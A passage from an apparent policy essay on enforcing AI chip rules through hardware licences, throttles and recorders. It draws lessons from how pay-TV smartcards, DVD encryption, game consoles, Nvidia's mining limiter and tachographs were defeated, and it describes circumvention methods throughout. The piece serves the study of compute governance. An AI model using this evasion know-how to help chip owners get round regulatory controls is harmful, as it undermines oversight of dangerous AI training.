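Replacing 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. A designer might instead copy pay-TV and put the security functions in a part that is cheaper to replace, such as the network card that Petrie and Aarne favour for an interlock. This is enough only if the expensive part can't do useful work without the cheaper one, as a set-top box can't show the film without its smartcard. An AI chip can still calculate without its network card.

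### Piracy after the smartcard

Set-top boxes have become so cheap that operators often solder the card in and replace the whole box after pirates break its security. Other systems have no card and keep the keys inside the box's main chip. TV Tech's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* predicted that this would reduce card copying and the sharing of control words, because the keys never leave the chip. It also predicted that pirates would turn to restreaming, in which a paying subscriber sends the decoded picture to others over the internet. Conditional access cannot prevent this, because the subscriber's device has correctly decoded a programme the subscriber paid for.

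The prediction has held up. *Study: 174 Billion Illegal Streams During FIFA World Cup 2026* (Winslow, 2026) reports an industry count by GCI that includes 6.2 billion illegal streams of at least 90 seconds for the final alone. That is about three for every four people on Earth, so it can't be a count of separate viewers and is hard to take at face value. *What Industrialized Illegal Streaming Is Costing the Industry in 2026* (Scardilli, 2026) gives a security vendor's account of "piracy as a service", in which criminals sell ready-made illegal streaming. Vendors gain from alarm about piracy, but nobody in the business seems to think piracy has gone away.

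Operators have moved some of their defences out of the home. Sterkers (2026), in *It's Time to Win Back Viewers in the Fight Against Illegal Streaming*, wants the networks that deliver video to interrupt illegal streams, degrade the picture or replace it with a message to the viewer. Chip licensing has a similar gap, because the owner of a licensed chip could run a training job for a developer who would have been refused a licence, and the chip would detect no violation. A regulator would have to find that out from the owner's customers and contracts.

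### Living rooms and data centres

AI chips compare well with pay-TV on some of the six questions. BSkyB couldn't inspect millions of living rooms, and pirates could buy as many cards as they liked. The chips that matter most for large training runs sit in far fewer places, which inspectors could visit if the state let them in. Pay-TV also enforced a rule about conduct, that viewers must pay, by protecting one secret, so a single theft could break it. A cap on training is harder to break this way because it doesn't have to depend on a shared secret, although a method of exploiting a flaw in the common design could still spread from one owner to the next.

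Pay-TV operators also had poor records of who was watching, because a satellite dish receives signals without sending any back. One cable station identified pirate viewers by advertising a free T-shirt and hiding the telephone number from its legitimate customers, so that everyone who called was using a pirate device. Chip regulators would start with better information, such as the manufacturer's sales records and the electricity use of large sites.

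Some countries were slow to punish piracy. Selling forged British cards was legal in Ireland, so dealers in Dublin posted them to the rest of Europe. In Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to broadcast, few people regarded pirating its signal as a crime until 2002. American law was stricter. The Justice Department's *Undercover Customs Operation Results in Charges and Pleas* (2000) describes how customs agents set up a website and sold 3,577 pirate cards, mostly to dealers. DirecTV disabled the cards in July 1999, and agents then searched or interviewed more than 30 dealers. Selling such cards could bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. DirecTV also sued, and won $34 million from one piracy ring, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Slaps 80 with Piracy Suit*.

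A country that rejects a chip rule could shelter smugglers as Ireland and Canada sheltered card dealers. Tougher laws can also make the device less secure. Kuhn (1998), in *Pay-TV clone decryption becomes illegal in Europe*, objected that a proposed European directive would punish private discussion of weaknesses in pay-TV systems as well as the sale of pirate equipment. A similar law for AI chips could silence independent researchers, who may be the only outsiders willing to report a flaw that helps the owners.

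### Licences that expire

The biggest difference from AI chips is that a broadcaster keeps supplying something the viewer wants. A pirate who disabled every check in a card still needed a new control word every few seconds to get a picture. DirecTV could also send signals to pirates' cards, because pirates had to receive its broadcasts to watch anything. An owner who gets past the licence check on an AI chip needs nothing more from the regulator to keep using it.

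Expiring licences are meant to make chip owners dependent in the same way as pay-TV viewers. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes a version that manufacturers might add to existing chips through a software update. Its licences are numbered, like those O'Gara and colleagues describe, and each allows a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. To stop the chip, the regulator refuses to sign the next licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button that a national regulator or treaty body could use long after the chips were sold.

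A pay-TV smartcard worked until it received a command to stop, whereas a licensed chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. Petrie kept stopping as the default in his later off-switch design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Blocking messages helped pay-TV pirates, but it would only make a licensed chip stop sooner.

Owners could still prepare for a pause by saving up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. Licences also can't be too short, because the chip has to record each one where the owner can't erase the record, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. If a chip had 100 bits and each licence used one, a licence would have to last about 18 days for the bits to cover a five-year life.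 A regulator who announced a pause could then wait that long for the last chips to stop, even if no owner had saved up licences.

An expired licence doesn't have to stop everything. BSkyB could remove the film channel from one subscriber's card and leave the other channels working. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows a chip by degrees. This would make a regulator less reluctant to act on weak evidence, but like a permanent fallback speed, it would help owners with many chips.

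Old hardware is a bigger obstacle. DirecTV could make every old card worthless by switching off the old signal, but a regulator has no such signal for old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without governance features will stay in use for a substantial period after new ones have them. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests making the licensing update a condition of the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases. The owner will need these later, so they resemble a broadcaster's new programmes more closely than a licence does. These conditions would put pressure on a company that buys new chips every year, but much less on a state that has left a treaty and can manage for several years with the chips it has.

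Rented computing is the closest parallel to a television subscription. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account or limit which chips the customer may use, and Ansari lists this first among ways to enforce AI rules. A customer that loses access has no chips to unlock, although it keeps any model it has already downloaded.

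## Copy protection, game consoles and throttled graphics cards

Television pirates always depended on the broadcaster for new programmes. Someone who buys a film on disc, a games console or a graphics card has the whole product and may never need the seller again, which is closer to the position of a company that buys AI chips. Restrictions on such products are usually called digital rights management (DRM). The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) considers hardware controls on AI chips conceptually very similar to DRM.

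Film studios scrambled DVDs to stop people copying them. Console makers let only approved software run on their machines. In 2021 Nvidia made some of its graphics cards slow down when their owners used them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia's limiter is the closest precedent for AI chip controls, because it had to distinguish one kind of computation from another on a processor the customer owned.

### A film that has to play

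The electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood wouldn't release its best films on it without copy protection, so the designers added the Content Scrambling System (CSS) at the last minute, according to *Copyright and DRM*. It works through layers of keys:

1. Each maker of players receives a secret player key and builds it into its machines or software.
2. The studio scrambles the film with a title key, then encrypts the title key with a disc key.
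3. The disc carries about 400 encrypted copies of the disc key, one for each player key.
4. The player decrypts the copy meant for it, recovers the title key and descrambles the film.

If a player key leaked, studios could leave the copy of the disc key that it unlocked off future discs. But honest owners of the same player would be unable to watch new films on it, and the leaked key would still open every disc already released.

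The cipher was also very weak. Its keys were 40 bits long, to satisfy American export rules, but design flaws reduced its strength to the equivalent of only 16 bits. A computer that tried a million keys a second would need almost 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but less than a tenth of a second for 16 bits. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the algorithm and wrote a program called DeCSS that decrypted the films. Lawyers won injunctions against people who posted it, but it soon appeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who was acquitted on appeal in 2003.

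A stronger cipher would have taken longer to break, but the player still has to descramble the film for its owner, so everything needed to copy it is in the owner's home. The master key for HDCP, which encrypts the picture on its way to the screen, also became public. Once someone has put a decrypted film online, others can copy it without breaking any encryption. The nearest equivalent in AI is an encrypted model that a company ships to run on its customers' own machines.

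DVD player makers didn't fully share the studios' aims. Discs carried a region code so that a film could go on sale in America before Europe, but customers preferred players that let them turn the region check off. *Copyright and DRM* says that every maker therefore wanted to sell the second least secure player on the market, because customers would know they could unlock it while Hollywood went after the maker of the least secure one. Chip makers could face the same temptation if several of them compete for buyers who dislike a rule, so a regulator would need to test the chips itself.

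Software companies had a similar experience with copy protection on PCs. Hobbyists used debugging tools to find the parts of a program that checked for a valid copy, and removed them. A company could prevent this only by putting something the program needed out of reach, on a plug-in device called a dongle, on a licence server or, eventually, in its own data centre. The best dongles did part of the program's calculations. Petrie's security blocks work on the same principle, since each does a small job the chip needs.

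Film studios survived even though their copy protection was broken. By 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales, partly because copying a film was slow and inconvenient for most people. Studios could tolerate some copying, but a cap on the largest training runs might fail if a single developer cheated.

### The ban on circumvention

The film and music industries had also lobbied for legal protection, and the United States passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Section 1201 bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for people who have bought their copy. It also bans making or selling tools designed mainly to bypass access controls or copy controls. It doesn't ban the act of bypassing a copy control, and leaves the copying to ordinary copyright law. The law has limited exceptions for encryption research, security testing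 and making programs work together, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary ones every three years.

The ban on tools mattered most for DVDs, since the studios couldn't watch what millions of people did at home. An AI regulator would have far fewer sites to watch and could concentrate on the act of circumvention itself. It would probably need a new law, though, because Section 1201 protects locks on copyrighted works, and an operation counter doesn't protect such a work. *Copyright and DRM* criticizes companies for using such laws to stop people refilling printer cartridges and repairing their own devices. American courts have resisted some of these uses. In 2004 an appeals court lifted an injunction that the printer company Lexmark had won against a firm whose chips let rival cartridges work in its printers.

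The law can restrain the rule-setter as well. In 1993 an English court convicted a software company director who had used unlock codes to force a customer to pay a disputed invoice. The company's customers had to enter the codes regularly or lose access to their data. A regulator would need clear legal authority to withhold a chip's licence, and the owner would need a way to challenge the decision.

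### Consoles before 2013

A console maker controls the design of the whole machine, which the film studios never did with DVD players. It often sells the console below cost and earns the money back on games, so it loses money on an owner who runs copied games or buys the machine as a cheap computer.

In *Breaking the console*, Prado traces the locks to the Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985. A chip in the console exchanged a sequence of numbers with a matching chip in the cartridge, and kept resetting the console if the sequences differed. Owners found that they could disable the console's chip and run any cartridge, because the games didn't need the chip for anything else. A guarantee processor that only gives permission has the same weakness, unless an enclosure keeps the owner from reaching it.

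Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, had a more serious defence, a chain of checks described in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005). A tiny program hidden inside one chip checked a loader, the loader checked the core of the operating system, and the core checked each game. Microsoft was in a hurry and used ordinary PC parts, so the hidden program had to travel from its chip to the main processor unencrypted. A former employee said the developers thought nobody could listen in on such a fast connection. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built a device to intercept the data and recovered the program and its key.

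Others then noticed that the check on the loader let altered versions pass, because Microsoft had replaced one cipher with another that couldn't detect changes. Hobbyists and traders soon fitted modchips, small circuits that make a console accept unapproved software. Some games also had bugs in the way they read saved files, and because games ran with full privileges, one faulty game could give an attacker control of the machine. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, object that researchers cite modchips to justify new ways of detecting tampering with circuit boards, when the root causes lay in security architecture and mistakes in implementation. An enclosure around the first Xbox would have stopped Huang's listening device, but not the attacks through saved games.

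Steil also attributes the quick defeat to Microsoft's use of one lock to keep out Linux, amateur software and copied games, which led people with little else in common to work together to break it. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so Linux enthusiasts left that console alone. The PlayStation 3 also ran Linux until Sony withdrew the option in April 2010, and that December a group called fail0verflow announced that it had broken the console's signatures. The timing fits Steil's argument, though at least one hacker was already working on the console before Sony's decision. Similarly, a chip rule that affected only enormous training runs would give most owners no reason to help anyone evade it.

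The PlayStation 3 also exposed a danger for chips that hold only a public key. The console didn't contain Sony's private signing key, so nobody could extract it from one. But each signature depends on a random number that should be new every time, so a signature is in effect an equation with two unknowns. Prado explains that Sony used the same number throughout, so two signatures were enough to work out the key. Anyone with the key could sign software that the console would accept. A chip authoriser would constantly issue signatures in licences, and owners could study them all.

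### A console built to resist its owner

Tony Chen worked on preventing piracy and cheating on the Xbox from 2011, according to Microsoft. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), notes by the firmware company 3mdeb on one of Chen's talks, reports that the designers of the Xbox One treated the owner as the threat, whereas security on a PC protects the owner. The owner of an Xbox can replace any part, listen to any connection and imitate any component. The designers therefore trusted only the main processor, whose features were too small to alter cheaply. They aimed to make an attack cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600.

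The Xbox One treats everything read from the disk, and even from working memory, as untrustworthy, according to Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). A separate security processor on the main chip checks each stage of the start-up. It makes each key available only at the stage that needs it, and fuses stop the owner from going back to older software. After decrypting a game, the processor encrypts it again under a different key before putting it in memory. The keys also change between versions of the system software. Someone who breaks one version can't use that to decrypt the next, according to the abstract of the RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

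The console went on sale in November 2013. When Chen spoke in 2019, nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating in almost six years. Chen said it and the PlayStation 4 were the first game consoles to go that long uncracked. In 2024 researchers published attacks on the core of one of its operating systems. The hardware held until March 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen showed that precisely timed disturbances to the power supply could defeat the first program the security processor runs. TechSpot (2026) calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

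Microsoft can't repair that program because it is part of the chip. But the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as impractical for widespread use. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) reports that Microsoft had already added protection against such disturbances to a later model, the Xbox One X. Weston's slides quote an old Microsoft rule that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and add, "We aspire to do more".

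The Xbox One is the best evidence in consumer electronics that a device can withstand years of attacks from the person who holds it. Microsoft achieved this without a tamper-responsive enclosure. It made the processor a small protected area and treated everything around it as hostile. However, the Xbox One's attackers had much less to gain than a dishonest AI developer would. At a rental price of $3 an hour, a single AI chip earns $600 in just over eight days. Rohlf similarly objects to comparisons with the iPhone's security chip, which has held up well, because a state trying to escape export controls would invest far more than people trying to unlock a phone.

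The twelve years can't be credited to the hardware alone, because Microsoft had also reduced the number of people who wanted to break in. From 2016 it let owners run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee, which gave hobbyists much of what they had wanted from the first Xbox.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum rewarded people whose computers won a continuous guessing contest, known as mining. Making the guesses, called hashes, required very fast memory, which graphics cards have. By early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

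In February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. According to Peddie's *Nvidia takes steps to protect gaming business*, the driver slowed the clocks of the processor and memory when it recognised mining. Nvidia would also sell miners a separate line of cards that couldn't display graphics. The security company Sophos described the limiter as in effect a denial-of-service attack on software that customers had chosen to run.

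Nvidia didn't list the attributes. Its job was easier than an AI regulator's would be, because every Ethereum miner had to do the same calculation for the network to accept the result. The driver also checked the width of the card's connection to the computer. Miners often attached many cards to one machine through narrow connections, whereas a gaming PC usually has a single card with a wide one.

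*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes Nvidia's statement that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented owners from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, without the full limiter. Notebookcheck reports that mining speed rose from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it had inadvertently included code meant for internal development.

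Withdrawing the driver did little good. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, people had already copied it, and miners had no need for later drivers, which mostly improve games. The damage was smaller than it could have been because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because the check on connection width still worked.

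*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that would stop an AI chip from running without valid, up-to-date firmware. The faulty driver would then have been usable only until the next compulsory update. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such a system secure enough. FlexHEG would require several stakeholders to sign each update. They might also have caught the mistake, but only if they had tested the driver themselves before signing.

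Nvidia introduced cards with a revised limiter in May 2021. That August, NiceHash, a mining software company, restored 70% of the cards' full mining speed. In May 2022 it restored full speed on every limited card except two, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports. Within weeks it had restored about 90% on those two, according to Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*.

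Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, which left little else to mine with graphics cards. Nvidia dropped the limiter the next month in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti noticed the card was mining at twice its usual speed.

The dates allow a rough estimate of what the limiter achieved. Suppose someone bought one of the revised cards in May 2021 and used each NiceHash release as it came out. The card would have run at 50% of full speed for about three months, 70% for nine and 100% for the last four:

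average speed = (3 × 50% + 9 × 70% + 4 × 100%) ÷ 16 ≈ 74%

The limiter therefore reduced this miner's output from the card by about a quarter over 16 months. Mining could still be profitable at half speed. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned around $5 a day in profit, which would have covered its list price of $329 in 66 days. Half that profit would have covered it in a little over four months, so a miner who expected to stay in business for a year could still make money with the limiter in place.

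### Telling AI work from other work

AI developers can vary their calculations much more than Ethereum miners could. They can change a model's design, the precision of its arithmetic or the order of the work, and no network will reject the result. If a chip slowed down whenever it recognised a common training method, developers would have a strong reason to use a different one. O'Gara and colleagues list some cruder measurements, including energy, clock cycles and the amount of data moving to memory. These would be harder to disguise but are less specific to AI, so a limit based on them would also slow some weather forecasts and physics simulations.

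A throttle can also work without identifying the program, by slowing a resource that AI depends on. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tested restrictions on the L2 cache, which is fast on-chip memory, in simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Cutting the cache's capacity to an eighth made the calculations for reading a prompt up to 80% slower but hardly affected those for writing an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly instead slowed writing and hardly affected reading. The study sets aside changes to clock speed, the method Nvidia used in 2021, because they slow too many other kinds of work.

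These restrictions would have no software interface, so a faulty driver couldn't remove them. But the study assumes that nobody can alter the chip, and it relies on another system to decide when to slow the chip. An owner who disguised the work from that system would never trigger the restriction. O'Gara and colleagues count resistance to such evasion among the problems that need more research.

### Three products, six questions

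The six questions give quite different answers for the three products:

| Question | DVD | Xbox One | Mining limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who possesses it? | Viewers at home | Players at home | Gamers, and miners with many cards |
| Secret or conduct? | A secret, the unscrambled film | Both: keys to games, and a ban on unapproved software | Conduct: no mining at full speed |
| Does one break spread? | Yes, as a program or a copied film | Slowly: the 2026 attack takes physical work on each console | Yes, as a download |
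| Continuing supply? | None, since the disc is complete | New games, updates and online play | New drivers, which miners can skip |
| Independent record? | None | Partial: Microsoft sees consoles that go online | Partial: Ethereum's total mining speed was public, but not whose cards produced it |
| Can penalties reach the owner? | Rarely, so studios pursued distributors | Microsoft can ban a console from its online service | No, because the mining itself was legal |

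Online play gives console makers a second defence. Prado notes that people who unlock a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's network, and many players would rather keep that access than run unapproved software. The warranty conditions that Petrie suggests would put similar pressure on chip owners.

How each break spread matters even more for AI chips. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating a control should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. The Xbox One's protection comes close to meeting that standard, because the attack requires physical work on each console. Nvidia's limiter fell far short, because once NiceHash released its software, unlocking a thousand cards took hardly more work than unlocking one.

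### Does delay count as success?

Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One at the end of 2020, more than five years before Gaasedelen's talk. By the time of the talk, the console had earned most of the money it ever would, so the defence had lasted long enough commercially. AI chips become obsolete faster than consoles. O'Gara and colleagues put a chip's working life at roughly three years. If a control holds for most of that time, a later break might do little harm.

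A hypothetical example shows how much the share of chips with broken controls depends on their working life. Suppose a manufacturer sells chips at a steady rate and releases a new design every two years, and someone breaks each design's control four years after its launch. If owners retire their chips after three years, only the last chips sold of each design are still in use when its control is broken, and on average about 8% of the chips in use have a broken control. If owners keep their chips for five years, the figure is 40%.

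Breaking a chip's restrictions also gives its owner a reason to keep it. An old chip without restrictions may be worth more than a newer restricted one, especially in a country that can't buy the newer one. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested one of Nvidia's discarded mining cards for AI work, partly in the hope of easing shortages in mainland China. Nvidia had designed these cards for a job that no longer existed, and there were hundreds of thousands of them.

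A more basic objection is that chips can become more dangerous with age. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that better chips and algorithms reduce the amount of hardware needed for any given dangerous capability. If better algorithms alone halved the requirement every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 of the same chips in three years. An owner who unlocked an old 100,000-chip cluster at that point could train the model on an eighth of it.

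Whether delay is enough therefore depends on what the rule is for. If a government wants to keep a rival a few years behind, it can tolerate someone breaking the controls on chips that its own developers have stopped using. If it wants to prevent anyone from training a model that could help make a biological weapon, a four-year delay only postpones the danger. The delay could still be worth a lot if the government uses it to improve vaccines and disease surveillance, but the chip control would not be a lasting solution.

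The twelve-year figure for the Xbox One also measures the time until someone announced a break. Console hackers gain a reputation by publishing and pirates need customers, so the public usually finds out. A state that had unlocked its AI chips would tell nobody, so a regulator who relied on public reports could keep trusting a control for years after it had failed.

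## Tachographs and other compulsory recorders

A recorder lets its owner break a rule but leaves evidence for someone to find later, whereas a games console tries to stop its owner from running unauthorised software. Recorders of this kind are much older than electronics. *Monitoring and Metering*, another chapter of Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020), describes how James Watt collected royalties on his steam engine patents using a sealed counter of each engine's revolutions, which his inspectors read from time to time. A regulator could use an operation counter on an AI chip in much the same way.

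A closer modern parallel is the tachograph, a compulsory recorder of a heavy vehicle's speed, distance and driving time. European governments require it because tired drivers cause fatal accidents. In a 1998 study funded by the British transport department, Anderson examined plans for a digital version. He estimated that sleep-related accidents involving heavy vehicles killed about 50 people a year in Britain. He thought very strict enforcement of limits on driving hours might prevent half of these deaths, while a breakdown in control might double them.

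The inversion applies here because a haulage company earns more when its trucks keep moving, and its drivers get home sooner. In a union poll that Anderson cites, 40% of employed drivers said someone had asked them to exceed their hours in the previous month. Some companies want accurate records, for instance to catch drivers stealing fuel, but they can still gain from a false record of driving time.

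### From the gearbox to the inspector

As a truck moves, a sensor in its gearbox sends electrical pulses along a cable to a recording unit near the speedometer. Mechanics set the unit for the size of the wheels so it can convert pulses into distance and the pulse rate into speed. In the older version, a stylus scratched the speed onto a waxed paper chart that turned once a day, and the driver wrote their name, starting place and odometer reading in the middle. New trucks have had digital units since 2006. Drivers insert a personal smartcard that holds 28 days of their driving hours, and the unit keeps a year of records.

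A wire and a lead seal hold the sensor in place. Licensed workshops fit the seals and calibrate the units, and their mechanics have a special card for this work. Inspectors use another card to read the records at the roadside. They also visit companies' offices, where they can compare the records with delivery documents, timesheets and fuel receipts.

### How drivers cheated

Anderson drew on a British survey of 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of the companies that ran the trucks.

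| Method | Driver convictions | Company convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfering with the pulses or power supply of an electronic unit | 23% | 18% |
| Interfering with the supply to a mechanical unit | 2% | 3% |
| Tampering with the recording unit itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The most common tachograph frauds involved no tampering with the equipment. Suppose a company sends one truck a day from Dundee to Southampton and another in the opposite direction. The journey is about 800 kilometres and takes 10 hours, too long for one driver to make every day, so the company should employ four drivers. Instead it employs two, who meet at Penrith, swap trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. Both tachographs work correctly, but a driver stopped by the police shows only one of each day's two charts, chosen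 to suggest a night in Penrith between journeys.

Other drivers gave a starting place with a common name, such as La Hoya, which 17 Spanish villages share, so that inspectors couldn't easily check the distance. Some companies' offices burned down after inspectors asked for supporting documents.

Tampering was often just as simple. Unscrewing the gearbox sensor by about two millimetres stopped the pulses, so the truck appeared to be parked. Drivers also swapped the tachograph's fuse for a blown one, and many still did this when one manufacturer put the anti-lock brakes on the same circuit. Petrie's proposed off-switches for AI chips also tie a security function to a useful one. However, a driver can manage without anti-lock brakes on most days, whereas a chip that can't route its data is useless.

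The most advanced device was a small cylinder, hidden in the cable and controlled from a key fob. One press reduced the recorded speed by 10%, a second by 20% and a third to zero, and a fourth restored the true reading. The survey included only six convictions for such devices, though intelligence suggested that they were becoming widespread. Police who stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find the device had trouble in court, because a sealed and apparently accurate tachograph contradicted their radar. When a regulator certifies a recorder, it also makes any undetected false records more credible.

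Convictions are a poor measure of how many people cheat. Anderson's contacts in the trade thought that 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. At some companies, 20–40% of the trucks showed signs of past tampering when inspectors examined them closely.

Mechanical tachographs took their reading from a rotating cable, and anyone who jammed it risked shearing the cable or stripping the gears. Newer electronic units used electrical pulses, which were much easier to interrupt. After the change, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold.

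European trucks also have speed limiters, which usually take their reading from the tachograph. A driver who only wants to go faster therefore has a reason to tamper with the device that records working hours. Anderson considers this a design error, and reported in 1998 that tampering with limiters was more common than tampering with tachographs. A flexHEG device that both counts operations and enforces a cap would likewise give an owner who only wants to exceed the cap a reason to tamper with the counter. A regulator that needs only the count would do better to leave out the cap.

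### What a paper chart preserved

In the late 1990s European governments wanted to replace paper charts with smartcards to reduce fraud. Anderson objected that inspectors would lose much of the evidence they relied on. Under a microscope, a chart showed the truck's speed second by second. It also recorded distance and where the journey began and ended. A driver who falsified one of these details had to make it agree with the others, and with ferry tickets and delivery notes that other businesses held.

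Suppose a driver uses the key fob to cut the recorded distance of an 800-kilometre journey by 20%. The chart then shows 640 kilometres between two towns that are 800 kilometres apart, so an inspector with a map can tell the record is false without finding the device. Anderson reports that inspectors caught most tampering through comparisons like this rather than by examining the equipment.

The planned digital tachographs would keep detailed speeds for only 24 hours and record only the regions where a journey began and ended. A suspicious record of 640 kilometres could then be explained as an honest trip between two other towns in those regions. Experienced inspectors could also sense when a paper chart looked wrong, while a digital record would show either an offence or nothing. Anderson concluded that paper systems lost their value gradually under attack but digital ones would fail abruptly,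 so digital units needed much stronger protection against tampering.

Designers of AI chip controls face a similar choice. If a guarantee processor signs only a statement that a training run stayed below the cap, it protects the developer's secrets but gives inspectors nothing to compare with other records. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing months of logs, which would help if inspectors could read enough of them.

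### Anderson's forecasts and what followed

Digital units arrived in 2006, and Anderson returned to his forecasts in *Monitoring and Metering*. He had expected drivers to exploit the changeover by swapping trucks, so that each could record five hours on a paper chart in an old truck and five on a card in a new one. The changeover took 14 years. By 2008 about 20% of the fleet was digital, somewhat more than normal replacement would explain, and Anderson suspects that some companies switched early because digital units were easier to cheat. The evidence is thin, since honest companies had also wanted digital records to help manage their fleets.

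He had also warned that drivers would destroy their cards to get rid of awkward records. A driver can do this by connecting the card to the truck's 24-volt supply, and may then drive for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity ruins about 1% of cards a year, so prosecutors can't easily prove that a driver destroyed one on purpose. A grace period for AI chips with broken licensing equipment would give owners the same excuse.

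His most alarming forecasts did not come true. In 1998 he expected wholesale forgery of smartcards, and thought a failure of the system could kill hundreds of people. By 2020 he was describing drivers who borrowed genuine cards from friends or got two because they had addresses in two countries. Officials set up a shared database to catch duplicates, but a driver could get past it by leaving out a middle name, which was much easier than breaking a chip.

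EU rules required digital tachographs to encrypt the pulses between the sensor and the recording unit, which made the old cable devices useless. Their sellers then offered a box of electromagnets that imitates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor from the truck to the box, where it measures false movement and encrypts the result correctly. The encryption still confirms that the pulses came from the right sensor, but it can't reveal that the sensor is no longer measuring the truck's movement.

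A power meter on an AI chip could have the same weakness if the owner secretly ran the chip from a second power supply. An interlock that covers every connection would be harder to fool, because the chip can't do useful work unless the real data passes through the interlock.

In 2009 the EU specifically banned devices that alter the data before encryption. It then required an extra motion sensor in vehicles registered from 2012. Since June 2019 new vehicles have needed a smart tachograph, which records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of each journey and every three hours on longer ones. Its radio link lets police read data from a moving truck. Anderson is judging his own forecasts, so his claim to have been mostly right warrants some caution. But regulators have since restored some of the overlapping evidence that the first digital units left out, which supports his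 main argument.

Digital signatures caused unexpected difficulty in court. Judges received them as long strings of characters on small printed tickets, and there was no approved equipment for checking them. The police went back to ordinary evidence procedures, copying a company's disk and sealing the copies in bags, including one for the defence. Regulators who want to prosecute using a chip's attestation would need to settle first how a court can check it.

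A legal change in March 2018 helped most in Britain. It allowed officers to issue fines on the spot for past offences visible in the records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold. Before then, foreign drivers had often ignored summonses to appear in court months after an inspection.

Inspectors still depend on comparing tachograph logs with records that the driver doesn't control. British police check a sample of logged journeys against a national network of number-plate cameras. Italian authorities calculate trucks' average speeds from the times they pass motorway toll booths, and drivers often park just before the booths. Officials told Anderson that the switch to digital tachographs had made little difference to how unrealistic journeys were first discovered, but that the newer cheating devices were harder to find.

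### Licensed workshops

Recorders need mechanics to install, calibrate and repair them, and those mechanics can also help the owner cheat. In the 1990s drivers bribed mechanics to wind the wire on a sensor's seal anticlockwise, so that the wire loosened instead of breaking when the driver unscrewed the sensor. Corrupt mechanics also set units to show about 90% of the true speed. Workshops held the seals jointly, which made it harder to prosecute the individual who had fitted one.

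Digital tachographs gave mechanics more power. If a mechanic uses a workshop card to set a unit's clock back from 10 July to 8 July, the entries for 9 and 10 July become unreadable. British mechanics must pass a criminal records check to get a card, but the owner of a crooked workshop can open another firm in someone else's name.

Mechanics also made it difficult to distribute the encryption keys. A telephone hotline would have been easy to abuse, as garage staff had already shown by obtaining unlocking codes for stolen cars. Instead, a new recording unit accepts the first sensor that sends it a secret key and stays paired with that sensor. Breaking the pairing requires a workshop card, and the unit permanently logs each change, but one model's log used the same code for a new pairing as for a power cut.

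Data centres will need people with similar powers, because technicians have to replace failed chips and pair the new ones with guarantee devices. Large haulage companies can get approval for their own workshops, and cloud companies would probably ask for the same. A regulator could agree but require every seal and service card to belong to a named person. The device should also log each use of a card so that inspectors can tell it from an ordinary fault.

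### Offences and rules up to 2026

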